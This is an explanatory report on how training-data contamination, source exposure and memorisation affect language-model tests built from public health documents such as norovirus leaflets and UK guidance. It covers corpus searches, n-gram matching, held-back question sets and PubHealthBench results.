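# Training data contamination and memorisation in tests built on public health documents

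## Public health documents as test material

Health agencies, hospitals and charities publish a great deal of advice that anyone can read online. Official guidance sets out what a government recommends, often for professionals as well as the public. Information leaflets cover one illness in a page or less. Patient education pages, such as those on the NHS website or the US site MedlinePlus, explain symptoms, treatment and when to call a doctor. People who test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use all of these documents. They write questions based on a page and put them to a model, or they give the model the page and ask it to translate, summarise or simplify the text.

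Developers train models on text copied from the web, where these public health documents are published, so a model may have processed a document before being tested on it. Its score can then reflect recall rather than the reading, translation or judgement the test is meant to measure.

### Why test builders choose them

A national health agency's page gives test builders a free answer key that few people will dispute. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) and the NHS website release their text under The National Archives' *Open Government Licence for public sector information*, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material as long as they credit the source. A test builder may therefore lawfully change a fact in a leaflet to see how a model responds. The licence bars any use that suggests official status, so test builders should not circulate an altered leaflet that looks like a real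 one.

The *Copyright policy* of ODPHP, the US federal office that runs health.gov, puts the site's information in the public domain. Reusing patient education pages takes more care. MedlinePlus lists its own health topic summaries and lab test pages as free of copyright, but it also carries material from private publishers and requires written permission to reuse that material beyond fair use.

The last reason to use leaflets as test material is that they are written for the general public, many of whom now ask chatbots about health. In KFF's *Poll* (2026), 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, the same share as had used social media for it. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. However, leaflets only partly match what people use chatbots for.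 In a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), people's reasons included diagnosing themselves and understanding lab results. A leaflet on stomach bugs covers little of that. Nearly all the users in the survey found the information helpful, but that does not show it was correct, which is one reason to test it.

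### A leaflet and two questions

The leaflet below is fictional, but its advice follows real UK pages such as *How to stop norovirus spreading*, a government leaflet last updated in April 2023.

> **How to avoid spreading norovirus**
>
> Norovirus is a stomach bug that causes vomiting and diarrhoea. It spreads easily between people and through contact with taps, toilets and door handles. Most people feel better within three days. Stay at home until 48 hours after your symptoms stop. Do not cook for anyone else during this time. Wash your hands with soap and water, because alcohol gel does not kill the virus. Drink plenty of fluids. If you are worried, call NHS 111.

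Two questions go with it.

- **Closed-book:** "According to UK public health advice, how long should a person with norovirus stay at home after their symptoms stop?" The model does not receive the leaflet.
- **Open-book:** "According to this leaflet, when can a person who has had norovirus go back to work?" The model receives the leaflet along with the question.

In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training. In an open-book test, it is given the document and must answer questions from it, or translate, summarise or simplify it. Here the closed-book and open-book questions have the same answer, 48 hours after symptoms stop, so a model can answer the open-book question correctly without using the leaflet.

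### What training leaves behind

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Its developers assemble a collection of texts called a training corpus, which often contains more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), much of it copied from websites. For each stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers stop adding text to the training data at a date called the training cut-off. The finished model stores the adjusted numbers rather than the texts, but those numbers can be enough to reproduce facts, habits of phrasing and sometimes whole passages.

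The same machinery gives a measure of how familiar a text is. The log-probability of a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ is the sum

log P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

that is, the logarithm of the probability the model gives each token in the light of everything before it, added up over the text. Suppose the model has processed "Stay at home until 48 hours after your symptoms" and gives "stop" a probability of 0.5. That token adds about −0.7 to the total (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 it would add −4.6. The closer the total is to zero, the less the text surprises the model.

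Three different things can have happened to a test by the time someone runs it, and it is easy to run them together.

**Source exposure** means that the document a question is based on was in the training corpus, whether or not the question itself was too. If a council had posted the norovirus leaflet online in 2022 and a developer's crawler had collected it, any model trained on that crawl would have source exposure.

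**Item contamination** means that the test question was in the corpus, usually with its answer. This happens when someone uploads the test file to a public site and a crawler picks it up. When a test asks new questions about old pages, the corpus normally contains the pages but not the questions, so there is source exposure without item contamination. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) assume this is true of PubHealthBench, their closed-book test on UK guidance.

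**Memorisation** means that a model has stored a text closely enough to reproduce or recognise its wording, not just the facts in it. The government leaflet has a clumsy line about washing soiled bedding "using detergent at 60°C using disposable gloves to handle any items". A model that recommends a 60°C wash and gloves could have learned that advice from any of dozens of pages. A model that is given the first half of the line and completes it word for word, including the second "using", has very probably stored the sentence. Exposure does not guarantee memorisation, because a model can process a page once and retain only the gist or nothing at all.

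Researchers define contamination differently. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, start from test samples that appear wholly or partly in training data, but acknowledge that it is surprisingly hard to decide how much of a sample must match to count. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leak that gives a signal for the correct answer. They generally exclude cases where the training data contained only the test's inputs, though they accept that such exposure will probably raise scores.

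That exclusion makes sense for a task such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, where the label is separate from the review, but it suits a reading test poorly. The leaflet is the input to the open-book question, and its fourth sentence contains the answer, so a model that trained on the leaflet also trained on the answer. Source exposure therefore needs its own name, and how to interpret it depends on the test.

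### Why the same exposure matters in one test and not in the other

A closed-book test measures what a model has learned about official advice, and official pages are the best place to learn it, so source exposure is not a flaw here. Palavalli and colleagues similarly call knowledge from training essential to closed-book question answering. Item contamination still spoils the result, since a model that has stored the answer to one question may be unable to answer the next. Memorisation is harder to judge. A model that recites the leaflet does give correct advice, but it may fail when a worried parent words the question differently, so the score could overstate how well the model will answer users.

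An open-book question is meant to test whether a model answers from the page it is given, but a model that saw the page in training can answer from memory. This matters to a hospital that wants a chatbot to answer from its own leaflets, if those leaflets tell kitchen staff to stay at home for 72 hours after vomiting or diarrhoea stops and public guidance says 48. The hospital needs to know that the model will follow the leaflet. A test built on public guidance the model already knows cannot show this, because the model can answer 48 hours whether or not it reads the page.

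A score's inflation is the part that would disappear if the model had not seen the test material. If a model gets 90% on an open-book test and would have got 82% without exposure, the inflation is 8 points. Much of the work is estimating the 82%, because nobody observes it directly.

Agencies often publish their own summaries, simplified versions and translations, so the answers to a test built on their documents may already be online. MedlinePlus, for example, offers the same content in English and Spanish. If a test uses the English page as the input and the official Spanish page as the reference answer, and a crawler has collected the Spanish page for training data, that is item contamination, even though nobody leaked a test file. Palavalli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to books, counting a different summary of the same book in the training data as contamination.

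### What sets these texts apart

Unlike most publishers, health agencies encourage copying. NHSX's *Making NHS.UK available everywhere* (2019) describes a free interface through which other sites can show NHS pages. NHSX, the NHS's digital unit, hoped that people searching for medical advice would find these pages instead of something worse. HHS's *What is Content Syndication?* describes a comparable service from the US health department for pages from its agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some partner sites load the text through a script when a visitor arrives, so a crawler that saves only the raw page may miss it. Many other copies are ordinary text, such as *Stop norovirus spreading*, a poster on an unrelated site that repeats the government leaflet almost word for word, with "two days" where the original has "2 days".

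Small edits like that one can make a corpus search miss a copy that a human reader would spot at once. Searches usually compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Changing one word in the middle of a passage changes every n-gram that contains it, so if n is eight, eight n-grams no longer match. Excluding the agency's own site from the corpus would not remove the text.

Near-copies of a document may also help a model almost as much as the document itself, and few kinds of text have as many near-copies as a page about norovirus. Palavalli and colleagues further trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on either test material or similar material with no test items in it, and often found about the same gain from both. They used news articles, chat dialogues and reading passages, so the result is only suggestive for health leaflets.

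Public health documents share sentences even when their authors work separately. *Norovirus information Dec 24* (2024), a local information sheet, warns against "helping to prepare meals for others until 48 hours after symptoms have stopped". The identical words appear in UKHSA's *Norovirus* (2025), a blog post from ten months later. So a page that postdates a model's training cut-off can still consist largely of sentences that predate it, and a leaflet the model has never processed can get a high log-probability because its wording resembles that of other leaflets. Singh and colleagues met the same problem in general benchmarks, where templated phrases made overlap harder to measure. The remedy is a set of control documents, texts of the same kind that the model cannot have seen, which show what a test result looks like without exposure.

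Agencies also revise their advice, often at the same web address, while old copies remain online. The NHS requires sites that reuse its content to refresh it at least every seven days, according to its *Content not licensed for re-use*. Yet The Bury Directory's *Norovirus* still carries an article from NHS Choices, the NHS website's former name, and Cornwall Partnership NHS Foundation Trust has whole sentences of the same text. nidirect, the Northern Ireland government's site, has a version that changes the start of the most infectious period to just before symptoms begin. *Norovirus (vomiting bug)*, a page from the GP surgery Westgate Practice, is nearly identical to the current NHS text.

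Some of the differences are substantive. The article in Bury suggests that adults with norovirus could try fruit juice. The NHS's *Norovirus (vomiting bug)*, last reviewed in December 2024, rules out fruit juice because it can make diarrhoea worse. A model that recommends juice in a closed-book test may therefore be accurately recalling an old NHS page. The 48-hour rule, sometimes written as "2 days", has not changed in these revisions, so it is an easy closed-book question but a poor test of whether a model is up to date.

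It has not come through a change of country intact:

- HealthyWA's *Norovirus*, from Western Australia, keeps most people off work or school for 24 hours after symptoms finish, and asks for 48 only from those who handle food or work in or attend high-risk settings such as child care.
- NSW Health (2024), in the same country, asks everyone for 48.
- Guilford County's *Norovirus Infection*, from North Carolina, has children back at school after 24 hours but keeps food handlers and care workers away for at least two days.
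- CDC's *How to Prevent Norovirus* attaches its two-day wait to preparing food and caring for others.

When public health advice differs between countries, a closed-book question that leaves out the country has several correct answers. A model's answer of "48 hours" may only reflect which country's pages were most common in the training corpus.

The disagreement is useful for open-book tests. A model given the HealthyWA page and asked when an office worker can return should answer 24 hours, whatever British pages it trained on. An answer of 48 would be ambiguous, because that figure is also on the page and the model may have picked the wrong line. A counterfactual document, which is a real document with a key fact changed, avoids this problem. If the norovirus leaflet is changed to say 72 hours and 48 appears nowhere in it, a model that answers 48 almost certainly got the figure from training.

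## Checking whether the documents were in the training data

Few developers publish the corpus they trained a model on. When the corpus is unpublished, a test builder can usually show only that a document was online before the training cut-off and that it appears in open corpora also copied from the web. This makes source exposure likely but doesn't prove it. It is better to run these checks before writing any questions, when the test builder can still replace a document without losing work.

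### List the documents and keep copies

The list needs a row for each document, with its web address, publisher, and dates of first publication, last update and download. Harris and colleagues collected 1,150 UK guidance documents for PubHealthBench, and *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), a test of questions people ask government, draws on 2,781 gov.uk pages. Searching for that many documents requires a script, which can only search for details that are in the list.

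It also helps to save the text, because pages disappear. As part of a drive to unpublish outdated content, the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT, 2026) has searched for its GOV.UK pages that had gone five years without an update and had fewer than 11 views in that time. One aim is to deal with AI bots that pick up false government information. A model trained before such a clear-out may have learned from a page that the test builder can no longer open.

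The date of last update can be misleading, because a leaflet revised last month may have contained its key sentence for ten years. Archived copies, for example in the Internet Archive, show roughly when the sentence first appeared, and the list should also have a column for that date.

### Search open corpora for exact passages

Some developers and research groups release the text collections they train on, and free tools can search them. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, which indexes 46 terabytes of text from the Pile (up to 2020), DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) and three web crawls from January to March 2025. A user enters a passage, and the tool counts its exact occurrences and retrieves the documents that contain it. A script can send queries in bulk.

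For each document, testers should search for the sentence that contains the answer to the planned question, then for two or three others, preferably oddly worded ones. The tool matches exact characters, including capitalisation, so a search for "2 days" will not find "two days" and testers should try both.

To score a whole text, Xu and colleagues cut it into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at each word. They then calculate

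η = (strings that occur at least once in the corpus) / (all strings in the text).

A text counts as clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty from 80% upwards. The measure was applied to 24 well-known tests. For reading tests, the search used the passage rather than the question, so those results measure source exposure. In SQuAD, a test built on Wikipedia passages, 40.1% of the sampled passages were dirty in DCLM-baseline. The share was 2.7% in one early 2025 crawl and 33.0% in another. A test builder who searched only the first of those two crawls would have concluded that SQuAD's passages were mostly absent from the web.

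The measure counts a string as matched wherever it occurs in the corpus, so a health leaflet made up of common sentences could count as "dirty" even if no single document in the corpus resembles it. To correct for this, researchers can retrieve the matching documents and check whether one of them contains a long stretch of the leaflet.

### How long should a match be?

Most searches of this kind use word n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The program looks up every such run from the leaflet in the corpus. A text of L words has L − n + 1 runs. The norovirus leaflet in the previous section has 76 words without its title, which gives 69 runs of eight words or 64 runs of thirteen.

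Suppose another website copied that leaflet but changed either one word in the middle or three evenly spaced words (the 19th, 38th and 57th). The table shows how much of the copy an exact search would still match.

| n | Runs in the leaflet | Still matching after one change | Still matching after three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72 | 93% | 79% |
| 8 | 69 | 88% | 65% |
| 13 | 64 | 80% | 39% |
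| 20 | 57 | 65% | 0% |

When the check looks for matching runs of 20 words (n = 20), three small edits hide the copy completely. Short runs survive editing, but they also match unrelated documents. For example, the seven-word phrase "Wash your hands with soap and water" appears on many pages about flu, food poisoning and handling reptiles.

Even a thirteen-word match can be too short to show that a particular document was in the training data. The stock warning from the previous section, against "helping to prepare meals for others until 48 hours after symptoms have stopped", is thirteen words long. If a crawl from early 2025 had included the December 2024 information sheet, a search for wording from UKHSA's later blog post would have found this match in text collected months before the post was published.

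For public health documents, no n-gram length is reliable on its own. A workable compromise is to search for matching runs of about eight words and then read the matches. Several matching sentences in the same order within one document are good evidence of a copy. So is a single sentence that two people would not write independently, such as the government leaflet's line with its repeated "using". A match on the 48-hour rule alone shows that the corpus contains the rule, but not that it contains the document being checked.

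Developers who clean their own training data can be less careful about false matches. In *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning*, Agha and Anwar (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on medical material. They first compared 30,058 candidate training rows with 16,303 questions from ten public medical tests, and removed any row whose question matched a test question exactly or shared even one run of thirteen words with one.

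That rule removed 4,015 rows, or 13.4%. Only 188 were exact matches, and the other 3,827 were removed because of a shared run. Almost all the removed rows came from two sources, a set of worked answers to US medical licensing questions (2,642 rows) and a collection called MedReason (1,369 rows).

The rows resembled exam questions, so the overlap here is item contamination, and the 13.4% cannot be used as an estimate for health leaflets. Some of the matches may also be false. Two questions about entirely different patients could share the thirteen words "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step in her management". Removing a few rows by mistake does a developer little harm, but a test builder who reports 13.4% contamination using the same rule could be seriously overstating it.

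Agha and Anwar could remove contamination only from the training rows they were adding. Their starting model was released after the tests, and they say its original training data may have included the questions.

### Look for copies at other addresses

A training corpus may contain several copies of a document but not the agency's own page. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived over 250 billion web pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month. But it describes its archive as samples of the public internet, and whether a monthly crawl includes a given page depends partly on chance.

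An ordinary search engine can find copies of a document if the query is a distinctive sentence in quotation marks and isn't limited to the agency's site. The addresses of these copies belong on the list, along with those of older versions and official translations. Anyone can look up an address in each crawl using Common Crawl's public index. FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of educational pages filtered from Common Crawl, keeps the exact address and collection date of every text.

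A block on AI crawlers on an agency's website today is poor evidence that its documents are missing from the training data, because crawlers may have collected them before the block. Websites state their rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, read these files for the million most visited sites and found that 9.5% shut out Common Crawl's crawler. In a sample of FineWeb-Edu, they found that over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that are now off limits to Common Crawl. The rules are also voluntary, and some crawlers rarely check the file.

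Most health and government sites do not seem to block AI crawlers. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, reports that 14% of 100 healthcare sites blocked them. It also found that, of 100 government sites, 64% had a valid robots.txt file and only 10% mentioned AI crawlers in it. CDC's file placed no restrictions on AI crawlers in February 2026, according to the tracking site StackFox (2026). In the UK, Government Communications, the government's communications profession, has committed to letting AI crawlers into its campaign websites so that AI search tools show the public official information.

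*MixtureVitae* (2025) describes an open training corpus whose builders selected government, charity and international sites by patterns in their web addresses, such as the ending ".gov", which matches both cdc.gov and medlineplus.gov. But the builders also tried to remove US government sites with wording that reserved rights, which could have excluded pages that carry a copyright notice.

The label "government documents" does not indicate whether a corpus contains health advice. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a large open corpus whose government section includes federal regulatory documents and transcripts of UK parliamentary debates, both of which are unlikely to include a norovirus leaflet.

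### Compare the dates with the training cut-off

A corpus cannot contain pages written after it was crawled. C4, a web corpus that developers have used since 2019, predates COVID-19, so it cannot contain the source documents for a test on COVID guidance.

The comparison is less reliable with current models. The useful date is when the answer first appeared anywhere, because a new page can repeat an old sentence. A model's stated cut-off may apply only to the main round of training, and developers often add more recent material in later rounds. They also sometimes update a model without changing its name, so test records should include the exact version and the date of the test. A chatbot that can search the web has no effective cut-off, so its result is a closed-book score only if the search function is off.

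### What corpus counts can predict

Finding a document in a corpus does not show that the model learned anything from it. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) looked for a link between what a corpus contains and what a model learns. They studied medical abbreviations, which are easier to count than advice, in three open corpora: Dolma (2.3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.2 trillion) and C4 (0.15 trillion).

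For each abbreviation they counted the documents that contained both the short form and its meaning. Raw counts mislead, because a page with "CA" and "cancer" on it may be about a clinic in California. So they drew a sample of up to 500 of the documents and had GPT-4o judge which ones used the abbreviation in its medical sense. They then scaled up the result:

estimated documents = (relevant documents in sample / sample size) × all documents with both terms.

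If 10,000 documents contain both terms and 300 of 500 sampled ones are relevant, the estimate is 6,000.

They compared these estimates with how often models could expand the abbreviations in CASI, a dataset of 5,887 snippets from real clinical notes. The correlation was between 0.56 and 0.72, depending on the model, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With raw counts it was weaker, at 0.44 to 0.66. The researchers also wrote their own set of questions, called MedLingo, which included the abbreviation "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable". It appeared 10,766 times in a collection of hospital discharge notes, but only about 12 documents in Dolma explained it. Every model they tested on it failed except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

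This is good evidence that models do better on terms that appear often in their training corpora, though common terms may also be easier for other reasons. The corpora studied are not always exactly the ones the models were trained on. For example, Jia and colleagues pair the LLaMA models with RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data. The correlation also doesn't measure memorisation, since a model can learn what "HTN" means from thousands of pages without storing any of them. In a closed-book test on health advice, questions about rare facts are therefore harder, and a high score on the 48-hour rule may have little to do with any particular leaflet.

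Jia and colleagues also examined what types of documents the abbreviations appeared in. They took up to 100 relevant documents per term from Dolma and had GPT-4o sort them into nine types of source, using each document's address and first 5,000 characters. Patient health resources made up a median of 4% of the documents for the CASI terms and 2% for the MedLingo terms, compared with 46% and 33% for research papers. The share of patient health resources varied widely between terms, and reached 42% for "ET", meaning enterostomal therapy.

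Those low medians offer little reassurance to anyone building a test on leaflets, because good patient information avoids the abbreviations that clinicians and researchers habitually use. A count of pages that explain how long to stay off work with norovirus would probably give patient resources a much larger share.

They also examined 12 disputed medical claims, such as a link between fluoride and cancer, and counted the documents that supported or rejected each one. For two models, OLMo and Alpaca, the share of documents supporting a claim predicted how far the model would endorse it better than the number of supporting documents did. Twelve claims is a small sample, but if a question has one answer in Western Australia and another in England, it is worth counting the pages that give each answer.

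### Removing government pages from a finished model

The cleanest way to measure what a set of pages contributes would be to train two identical models from scratch, leaving the pages out of one model's training data. Hardly anyone can afford to do that with a large model. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, tried a cheaper method called unlearning with text from UK government websites. Unlearning adjusts a finished model, usually by further training, until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen text.

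ODI reports that inaccuracy rose by 42.6% when models lost the gov.uk content. This appears to be a relative increase, which would turn an error rate of 20% into about 28.5%. In one test, the altered models misinformed users about whether they could get Child Benefit. The effect differed between subjects, so the same figure may not apply to vaccination or food hygiene.

ODI describes the experiment as removing the websites from the models' training data, but the experiment used unlearning instead of retraining the models without those pages. A model trained without the government's norovirus leaflet would still have learned the 48-hour rule from posters, surgery websites and news stories. After unlearning the leaflet, a model may lose the rule altogether, and may also lose some of what it knew about other stomach bugs. The experiment would then overstate what the leaflet contributed. It can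 also understate the leaflet's contribution, because unlearned models sometimes still produce the information when asked in a different way.

Unlearning an equal amount of unrelated text would serve as a control for the first problem. If that harms the answers nearly as much, the pages themselves explain little of the damage. Without this control, the 42.6% is best read as a sign that the models' answers depend on gov.uk content. It does not measure how much any test score is inflated.

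ODI's second experiment tested recall of statistics from data.gov.uk, the government's open data site. Across 195 queries, models gave the correct official figure five times, or 2.6%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. ODI also counted 13,556 data.gov.uk pages in Common Crawl as of April 2024, but the site is mainly a catalogue, whose pages describe datasets and link to the files that hold the numbers. A crawler can save thousands of those pages without collecting any statistics. ODI itself attributes the poor recall to the formats in which government publishes data.

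A count of pages from a health agency's domain has the same limitation. If the advice is in a linked PDF leaflet, the corpus may contain the page that announces the leaflet but not the leaflet itself.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* points to ODI's work as evidence that gov.uk is an important part of training corpora, and adds that models often cite the site. The unlearning result supports this, though that result has limits. The citations are weaker evidence, since a model could guess that the answer to a question about British benefits is on gov.uk.

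### When developers name patient information as a source

Sometimes the developer says which documents went into the system, so no search is needed. It still matters whether the model was trained on them or only retrieves them. In retrieval, a search program finds passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model with the question. The model's stored numbers do not change.

The two are easy to confuse in print. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026) describes MIND, a system that answers questions about psychiatric medicines. The paper describes MIND as "trained exclusively" on patient education resources and lists seven sources for its information on the antidepressant escitalopram. Three are US professional bodies, for psychiatrists, child psychiatrists and paediatricians. The others are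 the drug regulator FDA, the National Library of Medicine, the mental health charity NAMI and UpToDate, an online medical reference.

MIND, the system that Hish and colleagues describe in their methods section, combines existing open models, such as those in the Llama family, with a searchable store of the documents and some approved example answers in the prompt. They avoided updating the model on clinical data. By the definitions used here, each question put to MIND is an open-book test. It answered 38 of 50 questions about escitalopram and replied that no answer was available for the other 12, as a system tied to a small set of documents should.

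The underlying model had already been trained, quite possibly on some of the same public pages. If MIND answers a question about side effects correctly, the answer may come from the retrieved passage or from that earlier training. Asking the question again with retrieval switched off would help to tell which.

GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant for its own website, similarly retrieves GOV.UK pages and asks the model to ignore its earlier training data, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from DSIT, the UK's technology department. The request may change what the model writes, but it doesn't remove anything the model has learned.

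Other medical models have trained on material of this kind. *A Survey on Large Language Models from General Purpose to Medical Applications* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) lists the training sources of about 40 of them. GPT-doctor and LingDan used package inserts, the information sheets that come with medicines, and GPT-doctor also used medical websites. Apollo, JMLR, Aloe and Meditron (discussed later in this report) used clinical guidelines. A test built on the same guidelines or inserts would have source exposure in these models by design. However, "medical website" is a broad label, and only the developer's own description can show whether it includes patient leaflets.

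When the description is vague, the technical details can help show whether it refers to training or retrieval. A training run has a dataset size in tokens or examples, a number of passes over the data and a learning rate. A retrieval system has an index or "vector store", and its description will mention passages added to the prompt.

### Record what a secret corpus leaves open

After these checks, each document should have an entry for each model in the test. Four outcomes cover most cases.

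| Finding | What to record |
|---|---|
| The text is in the released corpus of the model under test | Source exposure, with the corpus version and the matching passage |
| The text is in an open web corpus, but the model's own corpus is secret | Probable source exposure |
| The page is older than the cut-off, but no search found it | Unknown, with the corpora, the search strings and the date |
| The answer first appeared after the cut-off | No source exposure to the answer, unless later training or web search supplied it |

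The third outcome is the one people most often misreport as "not contaminated". It is safer to assume that a model has seen a public page from a national agency, as Harris and colleagues do for parts of their collection. The paper on OpenWHO, a health translation test, also reports a search of corpora for the test's texts, but such a search cannot rule out exposure for a model whose training corpus nobody outside the company has examined.

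The number of passages searched is also worth recording, because a small sample can miss a document that is only partly in the corpus. Jia and colleagues searched Dolma and C4 for ten randomly chosen sentences from CASI and found none. If a quarter of CASI's sentences had been in those corpora, ten random picks would still have missed them all about 6% of the time. If only a tenth had been there, thirty picks would have missed them all about 4% of the time, and a script can run thirty searches in minutes. The results are worth saving because search tools can go offline, as the RedPajama index did while Jia and colleagues were still working on their study.

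Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training corpus is secret. The researchers left the model out of the CASI test because CASI had been public for years and might have been in that corpus. They did test the model on MedLingo, whose questions were new.

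## Writing new questions from public documents

The most common safeguard against contamination is to write new questions about existing public documents. A model cannot have memorised questions written after its training ended, so a new test starts out free of item contamination.

That protection weakens once the questions are online. New questions also don't reduce source exposure, because the pages are still public. A test builder can also write a question from scratch and in effect reproduce an old one. For example, many advice pages already have some version of "How long should I stay off work with norovirus?" with the answer underneath.

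### From 1,150 documents to 8,090 questions

UKHSA's PubHealthBench is a large-scale example of this approach. Harris and colleagues used language models for most of the work because writing thousands of questions by hand is slow and would have to be repeated often as guidance changes.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Collect current guidance from GOV.UK | 1,150 documents |
| Split the documents at their headings | 20,488 chunks |
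| Drop chunks that contain no public health recommendation or exceed about 2,000 words | 7,946 chunks |
| Have Llama-3.3-70B write two questions per chunk | 15,666 questions |
| Drop questions that an older Llama model flags as faulty | 14,440 questions |
| Drop questions on withdrawn guidance and balance web pages against PDFs | 8,090 questions from 687 documents |

Each question has one correct option and six wrong ones. Llama-3.3-70B received the chunk and the neighbouring chunks for context. It was told to name the disease, population and place in the question, since test-takers would not have the page, and to make the wrong options plausible enough to challenge an expert. The multiple-choice prompt adds that the question concerns UKHSA guidance as it stood on GOV.UK on 8 January 2025. This removes most of the problem described earlier with norovirus advice, where the right answer depends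 on the country and the year.

The error filter was deliberately strict, since losing good questions matters little when a model can write another thousand overnight. Even people find it hard to decide what counts as a bad question. Two experts sorted 150 early questions into valid ones and four kinds of faulty ones, and they agreed on 81% of them. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.39.

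Harris and colleagues are confident that PubHealthBench had no item contamination at release, because they generated every question themselves. They assume some source exposure, and Harris writes in a personal blog post that it is "very likely" that models trained on UK guidance. This exposure is not a flaw in a closed-book test, but it is a problem for anyone who reuses the questions in an open-book test, as the follow-up study below shows.

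### The ceiling and the human score

Experts reviewed 800 of the questions and judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid. In most of those, one of the "wrong" options was as good as the official answer, so a well-informed model should still get about half of them right:

94.5% + (5.5% / 2) ≈ 97%.

For a human comparison, five staff members who were not public health specialists answered 600 questions between them. They could use search engines, which the models could not, but no AI tools, and the instructions suggested spending no more than two minutes per question. Their score of 88% measures how well non-specialists do with a quick search.

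In a follow-up, *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models passages retrieved from the same guidance. Nine scored above the supposed ceiling, and Llama-3.3-70B, which had written the questions, reached 99.5%. A model with the source passage in its prompt can probably tell which of two good answers the question writer took from that passage.

A model that had memorised the passage could do the same without being shown it, so a closed-book score well above 97% would be a reason to check for memorisation. The original results contain a faint hint of this. On the 42 reviewed questions classed as invalid, the models averaged 60% and GPT-4.1 scored 79%, while guessing at random between two good answers would give 50%. But 42 questions is a small sample, GPT-4.1 was the best of 24 models, and the official answer may stand out for some other reason, such as its length.

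The follow-up also illustrates the open-book problem. When the models received just one passage, it was the right one for at most 80% of questions, yet accuracy stayed high. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a neighbouring passage may have contained the answer or helped to rule out wrong options. The models may also have learned the answers in training, since Llama-3.3-70B scored 87.4% with no passage.

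### Keeping some questions back

Harris and colleagues retained about 4,000 unused questions as a potential internal held-back set. If earlier models score about the same on the public and held-back questions, but a new model gets 95% on the public ones and 88% on the held-back ones, the new model has probably trained on the public file.

A held-back set can reveal only item contamination. Both sets of questions come from the same kind of public guidance, so source exposure raises both scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

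All the retained questions come from PDFs, which were often longer than the web pages, so the retained and published sets may differ in difficulty. UKHSA would need to run some models on both sets at release and record the gap in scores, so that it can tell later whether the gap has grown. Llama-3.3-70B also wrote two questions per chunk, so there may be a published question about the same paragraph as a private one, and a model that trains on the published question may learn enough to answer both. Holding back whole documents avoids this. Private questions also have to stay private during testing, so it is worth checking whether a commercial provider's terms allow it to train on what testers send.

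### Taking away the answer options

Three of the models tested in 2025, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o1, scored above 90% when given options to choose from. Harris and colleagues then put 760 of the questions to the models without the options and had GPT-4o-mini judge the written answers. No model scored above 75%. The smallest drop was 17 points, which left o1 on 74%. GPT-4.5, the best model on multiple choice, fell 33 points to 59%. Phi-4-4B, a small open model, fell 63 points to 19%.

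Some of these drops need adjusting. GPT-4o appears to lose only 19 points, but it refused many of the multiple-choice questions, and refusals counted as wrong. Excluding refusals raises its multiple-choice score from 80.7% to 91.8% and increases its drop to as much as 31 points.

**Guessing** explains part of the difference. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest among the m options it cannot rule out. Its score s is then

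s = k + (1 − k)/m, which gives k = (ms − 1)/(m − 1).

| Model | Multiple-choice score | k if it guesses among all seven | k if it can always narrow it to two | Free-text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 91.8% | 90% | 84% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 78% | 62% | 19% |

Even if the models could always narrow the options to two, guessing would account for only about 8 points of o1's drop and 19 points of Llama-3.1-8B's 62-point drop.

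Other tests confirm that the answer options help models. Feldman and colleagues cite a paper by Singh et al. (not the one on contamination discussed earlier) in which models beat chance by an average of 6.7% with the question hidden. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested models on a set of medical exam questions with four options, and again with a fifth, wrong option added and the order shuffled. Scores sometimes fell a long way, especially for smaller models.

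Partial recall probably explains more. One question asked how long a care home should keep up heightened surveillance after a scabies outbreak. The guidance says 12 weeks from when symptoms began in the last known case, but o1 answered four weeks. A model with a vague memory of the guidance might well pick "12 weeks" from a list but fail to produce it without one.

The rest may be due to the judge. It was instructed to pass an answer only if the answer omitted no key detail and everything it added appeared in the passages supplied, which were the source chunk and five related ones. A chatbot that gave the right interval and then added a true remark from another official page would fail. The judge was over 99% accurate when tested on 10,517 replies, but the researchers had made those replies by slotting known right and wrong options into templates, and real replies are messier. Three other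 judge models broadly agreed with it (a kappa of 0.64 across the four), but that doesn't show whether the standard was too strict.

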